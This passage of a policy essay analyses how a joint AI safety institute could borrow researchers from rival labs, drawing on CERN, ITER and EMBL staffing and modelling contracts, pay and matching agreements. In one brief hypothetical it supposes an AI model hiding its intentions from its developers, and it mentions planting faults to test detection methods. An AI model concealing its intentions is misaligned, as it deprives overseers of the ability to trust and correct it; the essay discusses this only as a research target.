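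| ITER project associates | 219 | Home institutes | Up to six years |
| EMBL group and team leaders | More than 110 | EMBL | Usually up to nine years |

### Who does the physics at CERN

CERN's own staff do only a small part of its physics. CERN's *Personnel Statistics 2019* (2020) counts 83 research physicists among 2,660 staff, about 3 per cent. Most of the others were engineers, applied scientists and technicians, many of whom built and maintained the accelerators. The people who study the collisions are mainly users, physicists who are paid by the universities or other laboratories they work for and may spend only part of the year in Geneva. In 2025 CERN had almost five users for every member of staff.

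Universities accept this because they can't do the research anywhere else. CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) has been the world's most powerful accelerator since 2009. A physicist who goes there is doing her own university's research, and her department would fall behind if it kept her at home. In the release-cost formula, her absence raises her employer's chance of success. The attraction also lasted through a long shutdown. The LHC produced no collisions for research from 2019 to 2021, and the pandemic limited travel, yet the number of users fell by only about a tenth between 2018 and 2021.

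AI companies own their field's equivalent of the collider, so Ines would leave the best equipment behind if she joined a joint institute. Secrecy is another difference. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, and a university, unlike an AI lab, loses nothing when a rival learns what its researchers have found.

Theorists don't need a collider, so they presumably come to CERN mainly to work with one another. The theory department had only 22 staff in 2019, but in 2025 it hosted 775 paid and 220 unpaid short-term visitors, CERN reports. A joint AI institute could copy these short visits more easily than the rest of CERN. On the figures used earlier, a two-week visit by Ines would cost her lab about $1 million in the race to lead, compared with $50 million for a two-year absence. Short visits suit people working out an idea together,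 but are much less useful for experiments that take months.

### How the experiments share work and credit

Most CERN users belong to one of the collaborations that build and run its detectors, of which ATLAS and CMS are the largest. An institute joins by taking on part of the work, such as making a component, writing software or covering shifts in the control room, and its funding agency agrees to pay a share of the costs. The scientists elect a spokesperson to lead the collaboration, but the spokesperson can't dismiss them or set their pay because they have other employers. At the end of 2025 the LHC experiments had 3,283 PhD students, more than CERN's entire staff.

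Authorship gives people a reason to do the less exciting jobs. A newcomer to ATLAS must do about 80 days of technical work to qualify as an author. After that, her name appears in alphabetical order on the collaboration's papers, whether or not she worked on the analysis. In 2015 ATLAS and CMS published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with 5,154 authors. A safety institute could likewise use authorship to reward people for its own dull jobs, such as maintaining tests and cleaning up training records.

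Readers can't tell from an alphabetical author list who had the important ideas. Jeremy Birnholtz interviewed physicists at CERN for *What Does It Mean to Be an Author?* (2006) and found that they judged one another largely by informal reputation. An alphabetical list would make Ines harder for outsiders to assess, and perhaps a little harder for a rival to poach. Her lab might like that, but she might not, because her prospects depend on people knowing what she led.

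ATLAS and CMS also show that rivals can work within a shared laboratory. They built different detectors for the same collider and analysed their data separately, and in July 2012 they announced the discovery of the Higgs boson on the same day. Physicists had more reason to believe the result because two competing teams had found it. Teams from different AI labs could similarly test one another's safety claims at a joint institute. However, an AI lab could lose customers if a rival disproved its claims, a risk that ATLAS and CMS don't face because they compete for credit.

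### Pay and national shares at CERN

CERN's pay reviews mostly concern the people who build and run its machines. According to CERN's *2021 5YR Staff salary review FAQ*, its main recruitment market is the private sector, especially high-tech firms. It aims to pay professional staff enough to attract people from every member state, including those with the highest salaries. Every five years, CERN compares its salaries with those of other employers, the director-general proposes changes, and the member states decide.

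CERN's member states have not closed the pay gap with Swiss high-tech firms. Evrard (2025), in *Does the five-yearly review at CERN guarantee the laboratory's attractiveness?*, reports that these firms paid 41 per cent more than CERN in the 2010 review, 31 per cent more in 2015 and 9 per cent more in 2021. CERN did not raise pay generally to catch up after any of these reviews. Evrard was speaking for the staff association, which wants higher pay. The association's article *CERN’s Five-Yearly Review* notes changes in method, so the gap may have narrowed less than the figures suggest.

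CERN still has plenty of applicants. More than 21,000 people applied for staff posts in 2025, and CERN interviewed 720 and hired 218. In 2022 it started a new graduate programme and cut stipends for recent graduates by about 10 per cent, but more than 18,000 people applied to the programme in 2025 and 482 joined. CERN can therefore be selective, but these figures don't show how many of the best engineers never applied.

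CERN's pay gap is small by AI standards. If frontier labs paid only 41 per cent more than a joint institute, the institute would be offering Ines about $1.8 million a year, far more than a public body such as UK AISI can pay. CERN's success at recruiting below market pay is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI institute could do the same.

In a staff survey that Evrard summarizes, people at CERN complained about more than pay. Some asked whether it was still worth applying for a temporary post after the age of 35. Others said their jobs were so specialized that it would be hard to move into industry, or that engineers and technicians no longer had cutting-edge technology. The complaint about technology would matter most for an AI institute, because a model can become outdated within months.

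Member states also care about how many of their citizens CERN employs. Evrard reports that Germany pays 20 per cent of the budget but supplies only 6 per cent of the staff, while the UK pays 15 per cent and supplies 7 per cent. CERN's director-general warned that several underrepresented countries might make their support for its next collider depend on getting more jobs. CERN has no national quotas, but it now limits candidates from overrepresented countries to half of those it invites to interview. The share of new staff from poorly represented countries rose from 21 per cent in 2024 to 38 per cent in 2025.

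A joint AI institute could face the same pressure if each lab expected senior posts in proportion to its funding. This would guarantee every member some influence, but the director might have to pass over the best candidate because that person's lab already had its share. CERN can balance posts among its members because it has thousands of them and almost a hundred applicants for each one it fills. An institute looking for a handful of exceptional people would find this much harder.

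### How ITER borrows staff and shares authority

ITER has no working reactor for researchers to use yet, so its staffing depends more on political membership. Its members, China, the EU, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the US, want to learn how to build fusion power plants, and each gets work for its own industry. According to Loarte (2026), the members supply about 90 per cent of ITER's components in kind, with Europe responsible for five-elevenths and each of the other six for one-eleventh.

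Each ITER member has a domestic agency to supply its share. According to the ITER Organization's *2023 ITER Annual Report*, these agencies employ their own staff, have their own budgets and sign contracts directly with industry. Much of the expertise therefore stays with the members. They even accepted some duplication so that more than one member would learn to make the difficult parts. Europe and Japan, for example, both built giant magnets that surround the reactor chamber.

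ITER's central organization hires most of its people directly. In 2025 it received 3,386 applications and recruited 58 newcomers. Europeans made up 63 per cent of the staff, well above Europe's share of the components. The US had 42 people there and India had 19. Since 2022, ITER has tried to attract a wider range of people by simplifying its job requirements and opening more posts to people early in their careers. By 2025, the share of newcomers from outside the EU had risen from 42 to 69 per cent.

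Only five of ITER's 1,092 staff were on secondment, but ITER also had 219 project associates, who were still employed by their home institutes. Together, the two groups made up about 17 per cent of the combined workforce, close to the one in six at INPO, the nuclear safety body. India lent 152 of the associates, and the US lent none. Both countries could use the same programme, so the difference probably reflects how their institutes and funding agencies work more than ITER's terms. Similarly, if a joint AI institute offered every lab the same secondment contract, one lab might use it often and another never.

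In 2025, ITER published 52 associate openings and received 245 applications from home institutes, so it had some choice. But these figures are better evidence about lending engineers than about lending inventive researchers. Only 20 per cent of ITER's staff had a PhD when they joined. At the end of 2024, 657 staff worked on construction and 140 in the department for science and integration, according to the ITER Organization (2025).

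The agencies also pay for 12 of ITER's own staff, whom ITER recruits to work on cooling and vacuum systems. This arrangement could suit an AI lab that would rather pay for a post than fill it. The institute would choose the person, so the lab couldn't send someone weak. But the institute would have to find a good candidate outside the member labs.

Keeping expertise with the members made ITER hard to manage. An engineer at the central organization might see that a design had to change, but an agency on another continent held the contract and the money. The ITER agreement provides for regular outside assessments of the project's management, and William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the one in 2013. Its summary, which became public early in 2014, recommended a quicker change of director-general, fewer senior managers and less bureaucracy. It also recommended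 that ITER use its personnel system to improve performance and to align the interests of the central organization and the agencies.

Bernard Bigot became director-general in 2015 after the members agreed to give him more authority. He set up a board with the heads of the agencies, a reserve fund to pay for design changes, and project teams that combined central and agency staff. In a 2016 report to Congress, the US Department of Energy found that management had improved substantially, though it still saw risks to the schedule. His successor, Pietro Barabaschi, came from the European agency, Fusion for Energy, in 2022. The agency's *F4E Highlights 2025* (2026) describes "an increasingly close integration" with the central organization. That is the agency's own assessment, but it suggests that the two were still working on integration more than a decade after Madia's report.

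AI labs might like ITER's arrangement because it would let them keep their best people. One lab could build monitoring tools while another developed tests, and a small central team could combine the results. Almost no one outside that team would have to leave their lab.

Alignment research would be harder to divide among labs than magnet construction was among ITER's agencies, because nobody can write a specification for a method that doesn't exist yet. The central team would also need the power to make a lab change a part that didn't work. Governments gave Bernard Bigot, ITER's director-general, some of that power after years of delay. A company might refuse a change that would slow its next model, and it could leave the project more easily than a country can leave a treaty.

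### EMBL's nine-year limit

EMBL attracts many scientists who are ready to run their first research group. Most of its scientific staff can stay for no more than about nine years. A group leader typically starts with a five-year contract and, after an outside review, can stay for another four. EMBL provides core funding and shared equipment, so new group leaders can start ambitious work before they have a record of winning grants.

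The limit creates a steady supply of openings. If everyone stayed for the full nine years, 11 per cent of posts would become vacant each year, twice ITER's 2025 turnover of 5.5 per cent. Leaving is also not a sign of failure, because good scientists have to go too. The drawback is that a group may break up just as its work is going well, and its leader has to start looking for another job a year or two earlier.

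Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus came to EMBL in 1978 to lead a small group, in their first independent posts. There they identified many of the genes that control how a fruit fly embryo develops, work for which they shared a Nobel Prize in 1995. Both had left EMBL by 1981. Their case is not typical, but it shows how much young scientists can do when they are given independence early.

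*The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* (Lu and colleagues, 2023) traced 2,284 people who had completed a PhD or postdoctoral post at EMBL between 1997 and 2020. About 28 per cent had become leaders of academic research groups, a similar share held other academic posts, and about 15 per cent worked in industrial research. More recent alumni were less likely to become group leaders and more likely to go into industry. The study covers trainees, so it doesn't show where EMBL's own group leaders went. EMBL also selects its trainees carefully, so many of them might have done well elsewhere.

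A fixed limit of two or three years at a joint institute could make AI labs more willing to lend people. Ines's lab would have less reason to fear that she would stay there for good, though she could still move to a rival. EMBL's member states benefit when its alumni take jobs at their universities, and they can share in the published results wherever the alumni go. An AI lab gets much less if a competitor hires the person it helped to train.

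EMBL also appoints promising people before they are famous or expensive to keep. This could be a good way to produce strong researchers, but it might take five or ten years. Safety researchers who expect dangerous systems much sooner would consider that too slow.

Early independence may also be worth less in AI. A new group leader at EMBL has equipment that compares well with a university's. A 27-year-old researcher at a frontier lab may answer to a manager, but she can run experiments on models that no outsider has seen. Unless the joint institute had comparable models and computing power, she would have to give up her best equipment to gain independence.

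### What a joint AI lab could offer

To compete with frontier labs for researchers, a joint institute with slightly older models and lower pay needs to offer something no single company can, as CERN does with the LHC. The most obvious candidate is the ability to look inside several rivals' models at once.

Suppose Ines has found a way to detect when her lab's model is hiding its intentions. She can't tell whether the method works on models in general or depends on a quirk of her lab's training. Open-weight models from other developers would help, but they may be less capable or have a different design. At a joint institute, unlike at METR or UK AISI, she could both test the method inside the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and, if it failed on one, ask the people who trained that model why.

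The institute could also train a large model purely for research. A company has little reason to do a frontier-scale training run for a model it doesn't plan to sell, or to let outsiders see every step. The institute could record all the training data, save many versions of the model during training, and deliberately introduce faults to test which methods detect them. If the members agreed on a design that contained none of their trade secrets, researchers from every lab could discuss it freely and publish what they learned.

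Either attraction would be hard to maintain. The LHC has been the most powerful collider for more than 15 years, but a research model could fall behind commercial ones within a year. The members would have to keep paying for replacements, and cautious lawyers might insist on a design so old that the results no longer applied to current systems. Access to the labs' own models would stay up to date only if every lab kept providing its latest one. Ines would have much less reason to come on loan from her lab if rival labs kept their models closed to her.

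## Designs that could attract strong contributors

Proposals for an AI safety laboratory modeled on CERN tend to cover its staff in less detail than its computers and governing board. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023 is a partial exception. It would give researchers computing power, access to the labs' models, and help from engineers with experiments. Ho and colleagues expected the project's international standing to attract leading experts, who they thought would benefit from sharing information more closely in a community focused on safety.

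Ho and colleagues imagined that the US and British governments, AI labs and civil society groups would start the project, though governments would not have to run it. More countries would join later so that its findings would be taken seriously worldwide. The project would publish its safety findings, while its members could own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

They saw the diversion of talent and access to models as the main difficulties. They proposed dual appointments and advisory roles to address the first, and thought it might also shrink if safety work became an established practice, separate from research and development.

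They worried about model access because a participant could copy a model's weights, collect its outputs to imitate it, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. They suggested limiting membership, dividing up information so that few people saw all of it, and reviewing work internally. Their description of the project doesn't cover pay, unvested equity or how a lab would decide whom to release.

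### What later proposals add

After leaving OpenAI, Brundage sketched a more ambitious plan in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Companies and countries would build secure data centres together, then cooperate on safety, and only then work together to develop more capable AI. He argued that the best safety engineer in the world currently helps only one project, which may not be the most advanced. In the safety phase, companies would look for flaws in one another's models, and outside scientists would study the newest models on site or through special interfaces. Companies might join to avoid harsher regulation or nationalization. But Brundage left open who would employ the researchers in the safety phase, and he thought the lack of a detailed plan was the biggest obstacle to winning support.

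The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has done more work on recruitment. In 2024 CFG, then called ICFG, acknowledged that a CERN for AI "still only exists as a high level proposal". Its 2025 blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, proposes an institution costing €30–35 billion over its first three years. Programme directors would spend three months defending their plans, then get wide freedom to award grants and choose partners for five to seven years. Universities and companies would do the less sensitive research at their own sites, and in-house teams would do the rest. CFG also wants competitive pay and freedom from the hiring restrictions that have hampered other European institutions.

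A CERN for AI would hire its researchers rather than borrow them from rival labs. Its first members would be European countries and partners such as Canada. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* warns that companies could easily outbid a public project for talent, and notes that 55 per cent of top AI talent is in the US and the UK. It recommends hiring famous scientists who will attract others, and gives Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano as examples. But such people can also take others with them when they leave, as Irving did.

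Other proposals are further from a joint laboratory. The European Commission's chief scientific advisers want a distributed institute that would give academics computing power, data and training, according to Science|Business. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called in July 2026 for a US-led standards body. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* reports that he wants labs to vet key personnel and fund safety research adequately, but it describes no plan for staffing the body itself.

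Reports on the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI mostly concern its leaders. *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the three labs have approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese financial news report, lists Christiano and METR founder Beth Barnes among the possible science advisers. Neither adviser would be on loan from a member lab.

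*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 forum post, argues more broadly that a new laboratory trying to catch up with the leading companies, the version that seems politically realistic, would probably do little for safety. It adds that a version that would help, such as a pause followed by a merger of all the companies, is probably unrealistic. This is a fair criticism of plans for a European competitor, but it doesn't address smaller arrangements in which the labs stay separate and share some of their researchers.

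### Whether safety work belongs beside model development

The objection to diverting talent is that safety researchers may understand a model better if they work next to the people who build it, and that a lab needs its own experts to apply what others discover. If Ines invents a training method at a joint institute, somebody at her lab still has to make it work on the next model, and she may be the best person to do that.

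Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that a CERN for AI might be able to arrange access to several companies' models and compare them in ways that no single lab could. Working inside one lab is a handicap for that kind of research. Brundage's idea of studying models on site could also let researchers work close to the newest systems without joining the companies that make them. Irving once thought most safety work fitted better inside a lab, but he changed his mind after two years in government.

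In a submission to the EU, CFG argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made their breakthroughs by combining huge computing resources with dense clusters of elite researchers. CFG cites this as a reason to concentrate talent in a new institution, but it is also a reason to leave researchers where they are, since the labs already have the concentrated talent and the computers.

A researcher who leaves work on a lab's next release soon falls behind, because the model changes every week. Time away matters least for theory, testing methods, and questions that require a comparison between labs. An institute could choose problems like these, which don't require its researchers to work beside a product team, but it would still need dependable access to models.

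Others can easily interrupt that access, as UK AISI found in 2026. In September, it said Anthropic had told it that no organization outside the US had access to the model Mythos 5.1. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. A month later, Britain's AI minister announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A researcher who gave up a lab job for access to several labs' models would risk losing that access through decisions that neither she nor the institute controlled.

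### Five designs compared

The table rates five designs by how likely each is to meet the three conditions for a strong researcher whose work depends on recent knowledge of training. The ratings are judgements based on the cases and incentives described earlier, and they assume no special contract terms.

| Design | The lab releases her or fails to keep her | The law lets her do the work | She wants to go |
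|---|---|---|---|
| Central lab that hires directly | Fair | Poor | Fair |
| Consortium of secondees | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Dual appointments | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Distributed collaboration | Good | Fair | Good |
| Independent nonprofit with access to several labs | Fair | Fair | Fair |

**Central lab.** Ines can resign to join a central lab without her employer's consent, but her employer can counter with more equity and a bigger team, so the odds of getting her are only fair. The legal rating is poor because she must still keep her former employer's secrets, and it has no reason to license them to someone who has just left. She could work on theory, on open models or on a model the central lab trained itself. Her willingness to join is also rated fair. UK AISI has hired senior people at a fraction of lab pay, but in the earlier example Ines would forfeit $6 million in unvested equity.

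**Consortium of secondees.** A consortium has to ask each lab for people whose absence would cost it tens of millions of dollars, and a lab can meet a vague request by sending someone ordinary, so this design rates poor on labs' willingness to release their strongest researchers. The law is less of an obstacle than for a central lab, because the labs are parties to the arrangement and can agree on which secrets their secondees may use. The legal rating is still only fair, because labs will probably refuse to share their models' architecture. Ines keeps her job, which helps, but she could miss promotions and have her vesting paused.

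**Dual appointments.** If Ines spends two days a week at the institute, the part of the release cost that depends on her time falls by 60 per cent. Over two years, her pay for that time is $2 million and the race term is $20 million. With the other terms unchanged, the total is $30 million instead of $63 million. A lab might accept that, though it would worry more about leaks, because she could discuss its next training run on Monday and work with staff from two rivals on Thursday. Lawyers would have difficulty writing rules for those conversations, so the legal rating is poor. Ines would probably like the arrangement because she would keep her team, equity, access to the newest models and influence over what her lab releases.

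**Distributed collaboration.** Researchers contribute while staying with their employers, as those who jointly attacked published defences did in 2025. The labs have repeatedly allowed such projects, and researchers give up little by taking part. Companies can protect their secrets by sharing only results. That works for attack methods and tests, but not for a project that has to explain why two labs' training produced different behaviour, so the design rates fair on the law. The two good ratings mean that strong researchers will probably join, but they may not give the project much time, because a manager can pull Ines back to a product launch at any time without breaking an agreement.

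**Independent nonprofit.** A nonprofit recruits people who resign from their jobs, as Josh Engels did when he joined METR, so it faces the same counter-offers as a central lab. Its legal position is better because the labs grant it access by contract, but its staff can't share what they learn at one lab with another. The lack of shares in the pay deters some researchers, while independence and the chance to study several labs attract others.

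The weakness of this last design is that each lab decides how much access to give. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes limits on access under the programme OpenAI announced that November. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that nobody had access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo Research said its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people. A researcher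 who left a lab for one of these organizations might still have less access than she had at the lab.

### Contract terms that change the result

Better terms would help most in a consortium of researchers on loan from the labs, because the labs have to sign its contracts. A central lab can promise a researcher computing power and freedom to publish, but it can't make her former employer share secrets or rehire her.

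| Term | Who pays | Obstacle it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Director's veto over nominees | The institute, through empty seats and slower hiring | Weak nominees |
| Matched contributions by named seniority | Every lab, through its release costs | Fear of being the only lab to send someone strong |
| Continued vesting from a common fund | The labs or a donor | Lost equity |
| Guaranteed return with promotion credit | The home lab | Damage to her career |
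| Agreed lists of usable secrets | The home lab, through legal work and a higher risk of leaks | Doubt about what she may say |
| Reserved computing power | The labs or outside funders | Slow experiments |
| Publication rights | The labs, through lost secrecy and possible embarrassment | Company lawyers who block papers |

A lab could get around any of these terms. A veto like the one Bobby Inman used at MCC lets a director reject a weak nominee, but it can't make a lab offer its strongest researchers. The lab could nominate three competent people and call the director unreasonable for rejecting them all. A director would do better to name the researchers she wants and have the lab either agree or explain why not. She would at least learn whether the lab kept refusing the same sort of person.

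If the contract matches contributors by seniority, a lab can meet a requirement for a "principal scientist" by promoting someone shortly beforehand. Naming the individuals in the contract avoids this, provided the director also checks what each of them has led in the past two years.

A common fund for vesting changes a lab's incentives only when the labs' nominees differ. In the earlier example, $4 million of Ines's grant vests during a two-year loan. If three labs each paid $4 million into the fund and each sent someone with a grant like hers, every lab would get its money back. If one lab instead sent an ordinary researcher with $400,000 vesting over the same period, it would recover $3.6 million less. Sending an ordinary researcher instead of Ines was worth about $33 million to the lab, so the fund would offset roughly a ninth of that benefit. It would help Ines more, because she would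 lose nothing by going.

A lab could exploit the fund by giving its nominee a large new grant just before she left, so the fund could refuse to cover grants less than a year old. It would also need an independent administrator, because rival employers that tell one another what they pay individual staff could face antitrust problems.

Promotion credit means that time at the institute counts as time at the lab when managers decide on promotions and refresh grants. Ines's lab could technically comply by restoring her title but not her team. The contract should therefore describe the post she returns to, including its budget and number of staff, and let her remaining equity vest at once if the lab doesn't provide that post. This would make it expensive for the lab to break its promise, though the contract can't ensure that her old colleagues treat her as they would if she had stayed.

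The lists of usable secrets could have three parts: what Ines may explain to everyone, what she may use without explaining, and what she must leave behind. A lab that wanted to appear generous could fill the first part with methods its rivals already knew. To prevent this, the institute should list what a project needs and get the lab's answer before accepting the nominee. Brundage suggests piloting a related safeguard, which divides up knowledge of different algorithms so that one leak does limited damage. He admits this would be hard on a project's culture. It would also prevent some of the conversations the institute had brought people together to have.

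Labs can promise computing power more credibly than talent because, as Sastry and colleagues note, it is easy to measure, report and verify. An institute can check whether 10,000 chips have arrived but not whether a lab has sent its best scientist. A lab might still supply old chips or take them back before a launch, so the contract should state the type of chip and the hours, and the labs should hand over the capacity, or the money for it, before the researchers arrive. CFG would also reserve at least a quarter of computing and staff spending for basic research, so that quick applications didn't absorb it all.

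The institute could publish papers by default. A lab would have 30 days to object, and could do so only by identifying a secret on its list. An independent reviewer would settle disputes. A lab could still delay papers by objecting to everything, unless it had to pay a fee for each objection the reviewer rejected. It could also informally tell the secondee that an embarrassing paper could hurt her career when she returned, which a contract would not prevent.

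### Matching one lab's researcher with another's

In the earlier three-lab example, each lab did better by sending an ordinary researcher, whatever the others did. A matching contract prevents a lab from sending an ordinary researcher while the others send strong ones. Each lab agrees to send one strong researcher only if the other two do the same, and otherwise all three send ordinary staff.

If every lab signs the contract, each loses 10 by releasing its strong researcher and gains 5 from each of the three researchers, for a net gain of 5. If any lab refuses, each gains only 2.6. The contract prevents a lab from gaining 10.2 by holding back while the others send their best, so each does best by signing. Signing first is also safe, because a lab keeps its strong researcher until the others have committed. Without the contract, a lab that sent a strong researcher and got only ordinary ones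 in return would lose 2.6.

Making the promise last is harder. Three months into the loan, a lab could recall Ines for an urgent project and send a deputy. To guard against this, the labs could renew the arrangement together every six months, with the right to withdraw everyone if one of them breaks it. In the earlier example, a lab would keep such an agreement only if it valued each round at 68 per cent or more of the one before. Two-year rounds fell short because the AI race had an even chance of ending within each one. At the same steady rate, the race has an 84 per cent chance of lasting another six months, so the threat of retaliation would be strong enough to hold the agreement together. It would still just be enough if partners took a year to notice a weak replacement, but not if they took eighteen months.

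A deposit that a lab forfeits if it recalls a researcher would add some protection. Replacing a strong researcher with an ordinary one for two years saves a lab about $33 million on Ines's figures. Over a single six-month round, the saving is a quarter of that, about $8 million, so a lab that stood to lose a larger deposit would have no financial reason to recall someone. Forfeited deposits should go to a charity, because rivals that stood to collect them would have a reason to accuse the lab of breaking the agreement. The contract would also have to make an exception for researchers who fall ill or resign, and a lab might exploit it by persuading a researcher to ask to return.

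Matching fails more easily when some labs lose more than others by releasing a researcher. Suppose the three labs would lose 6, 10 and 14 by releasing equally strong researchers, perhaps because one has just launched a model and another is about to.

| Lab's release cost | Net gain if all send strong researchers | Net gain if all send ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 |
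| 14 | 1 | 2.6 |

The lab with a cost of 14 prefers the ordinary arrangement, so it refuses, and the others lose their gains too. Together the labs gain 7.8 instead of 15. Going ahead without a strong researcher from that lab doesn't help, because the lab with a cost of 10 would then gain only 1.2 and also pull out.

A side payment could save the agreement. If the lab with the lowest release cost paid 2, or about $13 million, to the lab with the highest, the three would gain 7, 5 and 3, and all would be better off than with ordinary staff. But each lab's release cost is known only to that lab, and once payments are available, every lab has a reason to exaggerate. If the other two each demanded 4, the lab with the lowest cost would be left with 1 and would refuse. The labs might do better to pick a start date that suits the one with the next big launch, although three companies that release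 models all year may have no quiet month in common.

A fourth company could also use the results without lending anyone. ETV Bharat reports that Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, so Meta might well stay out. If the institute published its findings, Meta would receive them while its three rivals worked without some of their best people. Each of the three would then lose more by lending researchers.

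For problems that need only one strong researcher, matching is wasteful. In the earlier best-shot example, a lab gained 5 when it sent a strong researcher and 14 when another lab did so instead. Each of the three labs would gain an average of 11 per round if they took turns, compared with 5 if they all matched. But the lab that went first would have to trust the other two to take their turns later, so short rounds matter here as well.

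### Loans that begin with a pause or an incident

Labs could also agree in advance to lend researchers only after a particular event. A training pause is the obvious candidate, because it would temporarily make capability researchers less valuable to their own labs. If a pause halved what Ines could contribute to her lab, lending her for three months would cost the lab about $3 million in the race to lead instead of $6 million.

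A clause that required only the paused lab to lend researchers would penalise caution, because that lab would lose staff as well as training time while its rivals kept working. The rivals could lend as many researchers, but an agreement that slowed every company whenever one paused would look more like a restriction on output and so carry more antitrust risk. The institute would also have to plan its programme around researchers who might leave as soon as training resumed. During a pause, they could repeat another team's experiment or attack a safety system, but they probably could not develop a new theory of alignment.

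A serious incident would be a better reason to lend researchers for a short time. Each lab could keep a list of named researchers who have already signed secrecy agreements and passed security checks. When one lab had an incident, the others would each send someone from their list for six weeks to help find the cause. By the earlier figures, losing Ines for six weeks would cost her lab about $3 million in the race. The lab that had the incident would keep its own safety staff, whom it would especially need then. METR and Redwood Research have shown that outsiders can find new vulnerabilities in a lab's systems within three weeks.

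The affected lab would have to let its rivals in when it least wanted them there, so it would be tempted to call the incident minor. Someone else should therefore decide which incidents count as serious. The US government's new AI task force plans to develop ways for labs to notify the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Those notifications could serve as the trigger, as could the proposed Standards Authority's incident-reporting rules. But the government set up the task force for only 120 days, and the labs have not yet launched the authority.

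If every report brought in a team of rivals, labs would report fewer incidents. An outside panel could read each report in private and bring in the rival researchers only in the most serious cases. Hiding an incident could carry a larger penalty than having one. The visiting researchers should look only at the systems involved. The affected lab should be able to refuse a person who works on a competing product, but it would still have to accept somebody equally qualified from the same company.
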